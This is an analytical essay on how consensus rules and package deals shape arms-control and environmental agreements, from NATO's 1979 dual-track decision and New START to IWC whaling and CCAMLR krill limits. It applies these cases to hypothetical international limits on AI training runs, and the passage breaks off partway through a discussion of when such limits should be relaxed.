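The 65 members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva have spent most of the past three decades disagreeing about which subjects to negotiate, and haven't reached the stage of negotiating a package. Its predecessors were more productive. Touval notes that several agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, started as drafts that the Americans and Soviets settled between themselves before the disarmament committee adopted them. The Conference did negotiate the 1996 test ban, but India blocked consensus on the text, so Australia took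 it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote.

The agenda that the Conference on Disarmament adopted for 2026 includes nuclear disarmament, preventing an arms race in outer space, and assurances that nuclear powers won't threaten states without nuclear weapons. Many Western states want to start with a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs, but other members have different priorities. Around 2000, China would agree to negotiate on fissile material only if the Conference also negotiated on outer space, which the United States refused to do.

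Governments at the Conference treat starting talks on one subject as a concession, even though in theory they risk little, because each can still veto the treaty at the end. Once negotiations are under way, a government may come under pressure to accept the result, and it can no longer demand talks on its own subject in return for letting them start. Rule 28 makes this worse because it requires the Conference to establish a programme of work each year, which also takes consensus.

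Members adopted a programme in May 2009 that called for negotiations on fissile material and discussions on the other main subjects. Pakistan then blocked the arrangements for carrying it out, and the programme lapsed at the end of that year's session. Pakistan feared that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stocks of material. The other subjects offered it nothing to make up for that, so the package failed for Pakistan just as K fails for C. Putting fissile material first, last or alone wouldn't have changed Pakistan's objection.

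A draft can fail even when nobody formally objects to it. In June 2013 the Conference's Iranian president presented a simplified programme of work. Dalbert reports in *No action on CD/1952* that no delegation formally opposed it in the meeting, but the president took no action because some members hadn't accepted it. Silence counts as consent only if the chair asks for a decision. Fihn reports in *CD discusses revitalisation efforts* that two months later the Conference had set up an informal working group to develop a programme of work.

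By March 2022 the members of the Conference on Disarmament could agree on a decision that recognized the "longstanding impasse" (NPT Briefing Book, *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). In 2024 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told them that such paralysis was unacceptable. "Something looks wrong if a disarmament conference leads to no meaningful disarmament," he said (UN News, *Deadlock over disarmament 'not acceptable'*).

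### Experiments with small groups

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of procedure by giving groups the same task and changing only the rules, whereas in diplomatic history the issues and the governments change too. *Group negotiation* (Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman, 1988) compared unanimity with majority rule, and groups that followed an explicit agenda with groups that had none. Groups that needed unanimity were more likely to combine their interests and achieve higher total outcomes. Majority groups with an agenda divided the gains more unequally and more often formed coalitions against the remaining member. The study found no support for its prediction that agendas would also lower a group's total profit.

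Their next study, *Negotiation in small groups* (Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman, 1989), did find that taking issues in turn was harmful. Groups of three negotiated over three issues with five possible settlements each, and those that took the issues one at a time were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements than those that negotiated them as a package. Groups that took issues in turn under majority rule did significantly worse than groups under any other combination of rules, so unanimity seems to have offered some protection against the harm from a sequential agenda. Individuals also earned more when the researchers gave them better alternatives to agreement, which fits the argument that a comfortable reversion outcome strengthens a member's bargaining position.

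*Negotiation in Small Groups* (Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman, 1987), an earlier version of the research, reported that groups whose members had equal power earned no more in total than groups whose members had unequal power, and that the unequal groups were no more likely to form coalitions.

Discussing several issues together seems to help people learn what the others care about. Weingart and Brett (1993), in *The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation*, studied groups of four. In their first experiment, with a sample of 84, groups that considered the issues simultaneously were more likely to agree and reached better agreements. In the second, these groups exchanged more information and understood one another's priorities better. Cooperative groups could overcome the limits of discussing issues in sequence because their members returned one another's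 concessions. Diplomats who trust each other may therefore be able to settle issues in sequence where more suspicious ones would fail.

Unanimity has also shown drawbacks in laboratory experiments. Miller and Vanberg (2014) had groups bargain over several rounds in which delay was costly. Proposals failed more often in larger groups, and unanimity led to more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups. In an experiment with 97 three-person groups, *Majority and Minority Influence in Group Negotiation* found that minority members under unanimity blocked decisions and harmed the group only when they were self-interested.

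A group can sometimes gain by waiting to decide. *When Unanimity Trumps Majority in Budget Committees*, a blog post, describes experiments by the economist Marina Agranov in which 288 participants divided budgets in small groups. Under majority rule, she says, people rush to approve a small budget because they fear being left out of a later deal. Under unanimity nobody can be left out, so a committee is more likely to hold out for a bigger budget. Waiting helps only if the budget may grow, though, and a safety measure can lose value while a body waits.

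The clearest test of bundling involves two bargainers who must both agree, as in a consensus body with two members. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) had pairs trade three items through computer terminals. On average only half the items were worth trading, so the bargainers had to discover which ones to include as well as agree on prices. Some pairs could make offers on any combination of items, and others on only one item at a time. The experiment also varied what the bargainers knew. Some knew neither the total gain available nor which items would produce it, some knew the total but not the items, and some knew both.

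Among bargainers who knew only the total, those who could bundle items did almost as well as pairs with complete information, while those who had to negotiate item by item did about as well as pairs who knew nothing. Without bundling, telling people the total led to fewer agreements.

To show how bundling helps, the paper describes a company negotiating several contracts with its suppliers. Both sides know that the best combination of contracts is worth $30 million in total, and the company wants $20 million of it. The company prices every combination so that it would gain $20 million from any of them. The suppliers keep whatever is left, so they choose the combination with the largest total gain. The two sides reach the best deal without revealing what each contract is worth to them. The company can't make such an offer if it negotiates each contract separately.

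When the gains were large, better information sometimes made deals collapse, because bargainers argued about fair shares and took more risks by holding out. The same percentages are unlikely to hold for governments, which answer to ministries and voters. Experimenters also typically pay out whatever a group has agreed, so nobody can take K and then neglect S. The results therefore help explain how members discuss and decide issues, but they don't show whether members will keep their promises afterwards.

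Even the pairs that were free to bundle tended to begin with single items and turn to combinations later. Bochet and colleagues warn negotiators against this habit of starting with the easiest items, because an early partial agreement can make it harder to negotiate the rest as a whole. The WTO fisheries talks are now in this position. The easy bans are in force, but members have not yet settled the subsidies for oversized fleets.

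## Renewing a capability while agreeing reductions

So far A, B and C have put K and S into one decision and carried out both. Members can also link a renewal to a reduction more loosely, and the result for C depends on which link they choose.

Members can treat renewal as a fallback, renewing the capability only if talks on reducing the danger fail. They can also go ahead with both renewal and reductions. Or renewal can be a concession that some members demand in return for consenting to a reduction that others want.

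A fallback would not work for A, B and C by themselves. Suppose they agree that K will start in a year unless they adopt S without K before then. A would gain four points if the talks failed and lose two if they succeeded, while B would gain three or lose one. Both would therefore make sure the talks failed. C would lose two points as a result, so it would refuse the arrangement at the start.

A fallback is more likely to work when the talks are with an outsider. Suppose a rival, D, would lose six points from A's and B's training runs but only four from accepting a limit on its own runs. D will accept the limit if it believes A and B will otherwise go ahead. But if A and B prefer their runs to any deal, they will be tempted to offer terms D is bound to refuse.

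Renewal alongside reductions is the package from earlier, worth two points each to A and B and three to C. The same package can result from a concession made to win consent, but then C is asking for a favour and the others can demand more in return. If A and B demanded twice as many training runs, and everyone's gains and losses from K doubled, A would gain six points, B five and C one. C would still accept. The same could happen if states raised a limit on AI training to win consent to new tests.

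### NATO's decision of December 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the American mainland. NATO had no comparable missile on land. Schmidt and other European leaders worried that an American president might not risk American cities to answer an attack on Europe alone.

NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979, without France. In the communiqué, NATO (1979) announced that the United States would base 572 new single-warhead missiles in Western Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which would replace older Pershings, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. The ministers also backed an American offer to negotiate with the Soviet Union as soon as possible on limits for both sides' land-based missiles of this kind. The limits had to be equal and verifiable.

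The United States would also withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads from Europe. The 572 new warheads had to fit within the reduced total, so it would have to remove about 1,572 older ones. The older weapons were outmoded, and the Pentagon had wanted to remove them for years, according to *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009), a collection of declassified American records. Withdrawing them was therefore a smaller sacrifice than it looked, but it helped governments present the decision as something other than a nuclear build-up.

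Very little in the communiqué was conditional. The ministers described the withdrawal as an integral part of modernisation, so it didn't depend on what the Soviet Union did. They committed themselves to deployment without waiting for the talks. They promised only to examine how many missiles NATO needed in the light of "concrete results" from negotiations. They didn't specify a number of SS-20s that would cancel the deployment or a date by which the talks had to succeed.

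Later summaries often tie deployment more closely to arms control than the ministers did. NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), a one-sentence entry on the alliance's website, describes an arms control effort "to obviate the need for such deployments". The introduction to the text in German History in Documents and Images' *NATO’s Dual-Track Decision* (1979) describes deployment as starting in 1983 if the Soviet Union had not stopped deploying SS-20s by then. Both present deployment as a fallback, but the ministers adopted renewal alongside a modest reduction and promised to reconsider the size of the renewal later.

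### How real the link was

In September 1979 the NATO committee preparing the arms control offer reported that the need for new missiles was independent of arms control, which "must be a complement to, not a substitute for" modernisation. According to *The zero option and NATO’s dual-track decision*, this report became part of the classified document behind the ministers' decision.

The committees had also considered the missiles before arms control. *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (Lunn and Williams, 2019) describes how a group drawn mostly from defence ministries agreed in February 1978 that NATO needed the missiles. The arms control committee began only in April 1979 and took that conclusion as its starting point. British diplomats had warned Washington that arms control might give allies an excuse not to deploy.

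Two governments tried to make the missiles depend on the talks. Denmark proposed that NATO postpone the decision for six months and meanwhile demand an immediate freeze on SS-20s, but no other ally supported it. The Netherlands suggested producing the missiles but waiting to decide whether to deploy them until after reviewing the results of arms control. David Aaron, who represented the White House, replied that he couldn't ask Congress to pay for missiles that NATO hadn't decided to deploy.

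But several governments could not have accepted the missiles without the offer of talks. An American official quoted by Lunn and Williams called arms control "a politically necessary ingredient" of the consensus. State Department officials had written in 1978 that West Germany needed it as "cover". In the running example, C would have allowed K in return for a promise to negotiate about S and a small reduction in which A gave up almost nothing.

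Belgium and the Netherlands joined the decision but postponed agreeing to host missiles. In June 1984 the Dutch government adopted a true fallback by announcing that it would accept 48 cruise missiles if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s on 1 November 1985. The Soviet Union had 441 by that day, so the Dutch agreed to host the missiles, though a treaty abolished them before any arrived. Unlike the alliance's promise to examine its requirements, the Dutch condition had a number and a date that others could check.

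The Dutch had also persuaded their allies in 1979 to mention that arms control might succeed well enough for NATO to suspend its own plans. Few governments expected to face that choice. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* argues that they considered new missiles necessary but lacked the political will to rule out a deal that left NATO with none. By February 1987, when a deal to abolish the missiles was coming into view, the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, had reservations about it but acknowledged that NATO couldn't reject it while the 1979 decision stood. The planners had kept the two tracks separate on paper, but their governments had spent years telling voters that the missiles might be unnecessary if the talks succeeded.

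### Deployment, walkout and treaty

In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed cancelling the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. Lunn and Williams write that his administration first adopted this "zero option" for public relations, assuming Moscow would never accept it. Moscow refused. By October 1983 the first missiles were certain to arrive that winter unless there was a last-minute agreement, according to *Missiles in Europe* (1983), a Heritage Foundation paper arguing for deployment. West Germany's parliament approved deployment on 22 November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out the next day.

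Talks reopened in Geneva in March 1985, just as Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The main obstacle was another linkage. Soviet leaders wanted Reagan to give up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned missile shield, before they would agree to abolish any missiles. An American diplomat's oral history, published by ADST, recounts that the Soviets separated the two issues in 1985, rejoined them in January 1986 and suggested separating them again that February. A summit at Reykjavik failed over SDI in October 1986. In February 1987 Gorbachev proposed that medium-range missiles "be singled out from the package of issues", according to *Gorbachev calls for nuclear weapons treaty*, and he and Reagan signed a treaty that December.

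The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by the end of May 1991. These made up only 3 to 4% of existing nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and both countries could keep the warheads. Its inspections were a much bigger change than its cuts, and the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) credits it with breaking new ground in verification.

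People who think deployment caused the treaty can point out that the Soviet Union accepted almost exactly what it had refused before the missiles arrived, and gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. *The Dual Track Decision and the INF Treaty*, a thesis by Sherrett, an American army officer, argues that deployment let Washington negotiate from strength. Gorbachev's memoirs lend this some support. The Pershing II could hit Soviet targets within fifteen minutes, and he wrote that the treaty had "removed a pistol held to our head".

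The other reading gives more weight to changes in Moscow. Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military might had intimidated them. NATO's planners had predicted that deployment would give the Soviet Union an incentive to negotiate seriously, but at first it ended the talks for more than a year. Soviet military planners had begun to rethink nuclear war in the mid-1970s because it would cancel out their advantage in conventional forces. According to Gassert and colleagues, the 1979 decision left less room for this rethinking. By early 1987 Soviet experts had also concluded that SDI would not work in the foreseeable future, so Gorbachev could stop insisting on limits to it. Reagan badly needed a success after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

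Gorbachev's two statements are compatible, since he could have feared one fast missile without being intimidated by the whole American build-up. Deployment probably helps to explain what the two sides traded, because without American missiles in Europe, Moscow would have had to give up its own in return for a promise. It explains much less about why agreement came in 1987 rather than 1984. Granieri observes in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that few people predicted the outcome, which is a good reason not to treat it as the result of a successful plan.

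The treaty lasted just over thirty years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it by developing a new medium-range missile. On 1 February 2019 the Trump administration gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had prohibited.

### New START and the price of Senate consent

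In April 2010 Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When the treaty entered into force in February 2011, the United States had 1,800 deployed strategic warheads and Russia had 1,537, already under the limit.

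The US Senate had to approve the treaty by two-thirds of those voting, so more than a third of those voting could block it, much as one member can in a consensus body. In December 2009, before the text was finished, all forty Republican senators and the independent Joe Lieberman wrote to Obama that they opposed further reductions unless he also had a substantial plan to modernise American nuclear forces. The previous treaty had expired that month and American inspectors had lost their access to Russian bases, so Obama had a reason to accept the senators' condition.

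In May 2010 the Obama administration offered a ten-year plan worth $80 billion for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, and at least $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. Jon Kyl, who led the bargaining for the Republicans, wanted more. In November the administration raised the figure for laboratories and factories to about $85 billion.

These sums overstate what the senators won, because the United States would have maintained its arsenal anyway. It was already spending $6.4 billion a year on the laboratories and factories, which comes to roughly $71 billion over ten years with 2% annual inflation. Only about $14 billion of the $85 billion was therefore an increase, and Obama favoured some of that increase for his own reasons. The money for missiles, submarines and bombers also included the upkeep of existing ones.

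The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65. Democrats and their independent allies provided 58 votes and Republicans provided thirteen. Kyl voted against it despite his bargaining. Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker voted for it, and a uranium plant in their state, Tennessee, stood to receive some of the money. Nobody can say how many of the thirteen would have voted yes without the spending, but seven defections would have defeated the treaty.

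The senators attached a condition that if the money fell short, the president would have to report to Congress on how he would make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. Congress soon approved about $7.2 billion for 2012 instead of the $7.6 billion Obama had requested. His administration then postponed a plutonium facility in New Mexico. Some Republicans complained that he had broken the bargain, but the United States stayed in the treaty. By 2020 the yearly budget for the laboratories and factories had reached $12.5 billion, almost twice its 2010 level.

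Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, and in 2021 they used the treaty's single option to extend it for five years. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would stay within the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a few days later that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither country is still legally bound by them.

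The modernisation half of the deal has continued. The United States is building new submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, and none of those programmes depended on the treaty remaining in force. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Much of that reflects later decisions and higher costs, so not all of it should be counted as the price of New START.

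### The whaling package that failed

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) suspended commercial whaling from 1986, but three members were still hunting in 2010. Norway had lodged an objection, which under the commission's founding convention exempts a member from a decision. Iceland had rejoined with a reservation. Japan issued its own permits for hunts it described as scientific research.

In April 2010 the commission's chair, Cristian Maquieira of Chile, and its vice-chair, Anthony Liverpool of Antigua and Barbuda, proposed a ten-year package. The three countries could hunt within limits set by the commission. In return they would stop using objections, reservations and research permits to set their own limits, and would accept international observers and a DNA register for tracing whale meat. No other member could begin commercial whaling, and the ban would formally remain. The commission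 can change its catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but Maquieira wanted consensus because an outvoted whaling country could object and continue whaling.

Whether the proposed limits were a reduction depended on the starting point.

| Hunt | Proposed yearly limit | Limit the country set itself | Recent catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Antarctic minke whales | 400, falling to 200 after five years | Up to 935 | 506 (2009–10) |
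| Norway: minke whales | 600 | 1,286 (2010) | 484 (2009) |
| Iceland: fin whales | 80 | 150 (2009) | 125 (2009) |

All three limits were well below those the countries set for themselves. But Norway could have killed more whales than it had the year before, and Japan's Antarctic catch would have fallen by only about a fifth at first.

The commission met in Agadir, Morocco. Maquieira was ill, so Liverpool chaired the meeting. After two days of private talks, delegations reported on 23 June that they couldn't agree. Australia and several other opponents of whaling wanted a date for ending the Antarctic hunt. Japan was willing to discuss smaller catches but not an end to the hunt. Governments also disagreed about whether to ban international trade in whale meat, which Iceland exported to Japan. Each side blamed the other for refusing to compromise.

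Both sides could accept the reversion outcome. The whaling countries would go on setting their own limits, and their opponents would keep a ban they had spent decades defending. Australia had also sued Japan at the International Court of Justice three weeks before the meeting, which gave it another way to stop the Antarctic hunt. In March 2014 the court ruled that Japan's programme was not for scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke its permits. Japan returned to the Antarctic in late 2015 with a smaller programme. In 2019 it left the commission, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

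The package would have allowed Japan 3,000 Antarctic minke whales over ten seasons. Without it, Japan killed about 2,100 over the next nine seasons and then stopped. The comparison is imperfect, because Japan might not have filled its quota and activists' ships disrupted several of the hunts. Opponents of whaling also had no way of knowing in 2010 that they would win in court. Still, rejecting a weak reduction didn't lead to the larger Antarctic catches that supporters of the package had reason to fear, though it also meant the commission gained no control over the hunts that continued elsewhere.

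### Which half was easier to reverse

The deployment of American missiles in Europe was surprisingly easy to reverse. NATO spent four years preparing for it while millions of Europeans protested, and four years after the first missiles arrived, the two superpowers agreed by treaty to destroy them. That agreement required both governments to want the same thing at the same time, but either could end the treaty alone with six months' notice. The withdrawal of the 1,000 old warheads lasted, but nobody had much reason to bring them back.

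With New START, the reductions were clearly easier to reverse than the modernisation. The treaty's limits had an expiry date, while the modernisation had no end date. Congress could have cancelled the new weapons in any annual budget, but once the work was under way, companies had contracts and senators had jobs in their states to protect. The reductions were also physically easy to undo, because the United States had met its limits partly by disabling launch tubes on submarines and by emptying fifty missile silos that it kept in working order.

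The whaling package never took effect, but on balance its terms suggest that the limits on hunting would have been easier to reverse than the acceptance of whaling. The permission to hunt and the limits would both have ended after ten years, and the whaling countries would then have regained the right to set their own limits. Their opponents would still have had the ban, but after a decade of approved hunts they would have found it harder to argue that the only acceptable catch was zero.

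In all three cases, the reduction could last only while several governments kept to it, but the owner of a capability could usually keep it without anyone else's agreement. None of these packages clearly included the safeguard suggested earlier for C, a permission that lapses if the reduction ends. The Senate's condition on New START protected modernisation instead. It required the president to reconsider the treaty if funding for modernisation ran short, but did not require anyone to review modernisation when the treaty ended.

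## Expiry, renewal and the default outcome

An expiry clause, like the one that ended New START's limits, changes the default outcome. The measure stays in force until the expiry date unless every member agrees to end it sooner, and it lapses on that date unless every member agrees to keep it.

Any member can then refuse to renew the measure until the others make concessions, even if it benefits from the measure. Suppose A, B and C share reports of accidents during training runs, and the arrangement lapses every December unless they renew it by consensus. The reports are worth one point a year to each of them. B can refuse to renew until A and C give it concessions on another issue, and each of them would give up as much as one point to keep the reports. If they refused and the arrangement lapsed, B would lose a point too. A member with no use for the reports could make the same threat and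 lose nothing by carrying it out.

### Four versions of the same deal

Suppose the three members have adopted K and S together and review the deal a year later. They need consensus to renew anything that expires and to repeal anything that doesn't. The table shows how each member fares, compared with having neither measure, if members can't pay one another.

| What expires | What holds without agreement | What happens | A | B | C |
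|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both K and S | Neither | Members renew both as a package | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| Only S | K alone | A and B let S lapse | +4 | +3 | −2 |
| Only K | S alone | C blocks K | −2 | −1 | +5 |
| Neither | Both | Both stand | +2 | +2 | +3 |

If K and S expire on the same day, the members face their original choice again, and the package passes again as long as they renew it in one decision. K and S would still fail if the members decided them separately.

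If only S expires, A and B keep their training runs whether or not the safety reduction continues. They would lose three points between them by renewing S and gain nothing new, so they let it lapse. C could offer them something in return for renewal, since S is worth five points to it, but C already accepted K to get S, so it would be compensating them twice.

C is in a much stronger position if only K expires, because S continues and C has no reason to accept a two-point loss from renewing K. But without the renewal, which was worth five points to the group, the members end up with two points in total instead of seven. A and B could avoid this by giving C at least two of the seven points that K is worth to them.

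C might prefer to ask for more safety, such as a second reduction that has the same values as S and also never expires. A and B would each be two points better off accepting than letting K lapse, so they would agree, and A would be back at zero. At the next renewal, C could demand a third reduction. A would accept again, because accepting would leave it two points worse off than if the three had never made a deal, while refusing would leave it four points worse off.

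If neither measure expires, C blocks any attempt to end S, and A and B block any attempt to end K. This protects the deal from hostage-taking but makes it hard to correct. If large training runs turned out to be more dangerous than expected, and C's loss from K rose from two points to eight, C would be three points worse off than with no deal. K would then do the group more harm than good, but A and B could still keep it. If both measures had expiry dates, C could refuse to renew them.

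Patient members who foresee this would insist that both measures expire or that neither does. If only S expires after the first round, C gains three points in that round and loses two in every later one. With the weight *d* from the discussion of repeated rounds, C should accept that clause only if *d* is at most 0.6. If only K expires and nobody can compensate C for renewing it, A gains two points in the first round and loses two in every later one, so it should accept only if *d* is at most 0.5.

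### Reverse consensus at the WTO

Under reverse consensus, a measure stands unless every member agrees to stop it. C could therefore keep S in force by itself, just as it could if S had no expiry date.

The best-known example is the WTO's procedure for trade disputes. Under the GATT, a ruling by a panel of experts needed consensus to be adopted, so the losing government could block it. The Uruguay Round reversed this. Since 1995, members have had to adopt a panel's report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or every member present agrees to reject it. Rejection therefore requires the agreement of the government that won, and it has never happened.

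By the end of July 2023, WTO members had adopted 202 panel reports and 124 Appellate Body reports in original proceedings, according to *From Confrontation To Coexistence*. But most other WTO business still requires ordinary consensus. In February 2025, a handful of members blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the rulebook, as Van den Bossche notes.

Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body also still require ordinary consensus, and the United States' refusal to agree to them has left the body unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, and the other members can't adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. Losing governments have therefore regained much of the veto they gave up in 1995. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this doesn't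 bind the others.

### Snapback and the Iran sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Russia or China could have vetoed new Security Council sanctions if Iran broke those limits, so the negotiators included a mechanism called snapback. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains that any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. The old sanctions would return automatically if the resolution got fewer than nine of the fifteen votes or if a permanent member vetoed it.

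A Security Council veto normally blocks sanctions, but here it could only block continued relief from them. Although the Council isn't a consensus body, this procedure worked like reverse consensus among its five permanent members, because after a notification any one of them could use its veto to bring the sanctions back.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback process on 28 August 2025. By then, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than forty times the agreed limit, and the snapback provision was due to expire on 18 October. The three governments had offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, only four Council members voted to continue sanctions relief. A week later, the same four supported a Russian and Chinese draft that would have extended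 the arrangement by six months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

Russia and China say that the UN sanctions on Iran never came back into force. They argue that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and so had no right to use snapback, and that the whole arrangement ended on 18 October. Most of the Security Council made a similar objection in 2020, when it dismissed a US attempt to use snapback because the United States had left the deal two years earlier. Even an automatic procedure depends on members accepting that whoever started it had the right to do so.

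Enforcement also depends on bodies that the automatic rule doesn't cover. Snapback revived a sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts to look for violations, but the Council never approved the panel's members, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). The panel's mandate also needed an ordinary renewal. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend it for a year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that Britain maintained the sanctions themselves still bind every UN member. By then the sanctions committee had no chair and could not do its work.

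Snapback therefore let the sanctions return despite any veto, as its designers intended, but it did not restore the limits on Iran's programme. Inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, and they still could not do so a year after the sanctions returned.

A, B and C could write a similar clause. If any member reported that another had neglected S, permission for large training runs would end 30 days later unless all three voted to keep it. This would stop A from keeping K after breaking its word. But C could gain two points by reporting a breach that never happened, because it would be rid of K and still have S. The Iranian model carries this risk. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the British representative argued that the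 process required only that a participant believe there had been a breach. A and B would probably want an inspector to confirm any reported breach. Alternatively, the clause could end S along with K, so a false report would leave C three points worse off.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows five states to have nuclear weapons, commits them to negotiate disarmament, and bars its other members from having such weapons. Because some governments were reluctant to give up the option of nuclear weapons permanently, the treaty provided for a conference 25 years after it entered into force, at which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

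The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. More than a hundred governments, already a majority, sponsored a Canadian proposal for one. Indonesia and several others preferred rolling periods of 25 years, which would have given states without nuclear weapons another chance to press for disarmament. Arab governments objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel stayed outside it.

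The president of the conference, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a divisive vote. On 11 May the members extended the treaty indefinitely without one. They also adopted a stronger system of regular reviews, a set of principles on disarmament, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The principles included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996, starting talks on fissile material, and making "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons.

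The 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was legally binding and needed no further action. The principles and the Middle East resolution adopted with it were political promises, and breaking them would not undo the extension. China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, although the principles called for "utmost restraint" in testing. Governments finished negotiating the test ban by the 1996 deadline, but the fissile material talks have never begun. A conference on the Middle East planned for 2012 never met, and a dispute over how to revive it caused the treaty's 2015 review conference to end without agreement.

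This resembles C agreeing to make K permanent in return for a promise that A and B will get round to S. The comparison isn't exact, because most states without nuclear weapons also wanted the treaty to last. The treaty stops their neighbours from acquiring weapons, and a recurring expiry date would have given every government a reason to prepare for its collapse. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. The treaty has survived, but its members gave up their best opportunity to ask for disarmament again.

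### Antarctic krill

Krill are small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 states and the European Union, manages the krill fishery by consensus. It had two limits on the catch around the Antarctic Peninsula and the Scotia Sea. One capped the total at 620,000 tonnes a season. The other, first adopted in 2009, divided that amount among four zones so that ships couldn't take it all from the same feeding grounds. No more than a quarter, or 155,000 tonnes, could come from the zone around the peninsula.

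The total cap had no expiry date, but the rule spreading the catch lapsed unless members renewed it. In 2024 members were also negotiating both a new fishing plan with higher limits and a marine protected area off the peninsula. Delegates reached a provisional deal on the two at a meeting in South Korea that July.

The deal collapsed at the commission's annual meeting in Hobart in October. The rule spreading the catch, which had been in place for fifteen years, also ended, because a single member could block its renewal. In Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024), Rodolfo Werner, an adviser to conservation groups, said that some members arrived with demands for lower catch limits, which led China to withdraw from the deal. He suggested that this also pushed China to block the rule's renewal. The Maritime Executive's *China and Russia threaten a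 fundamental principle of the Antarctic Treaty* holds both China and Russia responsible.

In the next season ships could take the full 620,000 tonnes from a single zone. They had caught about 498,000 tonnes in 2023–24, but in 2025 they reached the cap for the first time, and the commission closed the fishery at the start of August, four months early. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reports that some observers blamed the early closure on the loss of the zone limits. At the commission's meeting that October, the European Union and others proposed a similar measure to replace the lapsed rule, and Norway proposed raising the total to nearly 1.2 million tonnes. Neither proposal reached consensus.

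The rule spreading the catch was in the same position as S when only S expires, since fishing states could let it lapse and keep their permission to fish. Linking its renewal to the protected area may have made things worse, because members had renewed the rule several times before and then failed to renew it because of a dispute over the larger deal.

The cap survived the same dispute because nobody had to renew it. According to CCAMLR (2025), it dates from 1991, when members agreed that catches above 620,000 tonnes would require limits for smaller areas. The number was never based on a thorough assessment of the krill stock. But the current text, CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024), keeps the cap in place until members agree how to divide a larger catch among smaller areas.

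### When to relax a limit on AI

Any treaty limiting AI would face the same question of when the limit should rise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power used to train any one model, much as a recent draft treaty proposes. The cap rises a little each time they meet a "relaxation condition", and a high enough cap would amount to ending the agreement. None of the nine earlier arms and environmental treaties he surveyed named specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with members who wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

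Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is whether a condition shows that the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying to satisfy it without making AI safer. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it. The other two are how much freedom it leaves governments to change their minds, which he calls preservation of sovereignty, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. He puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This is how he rates the main candidates:

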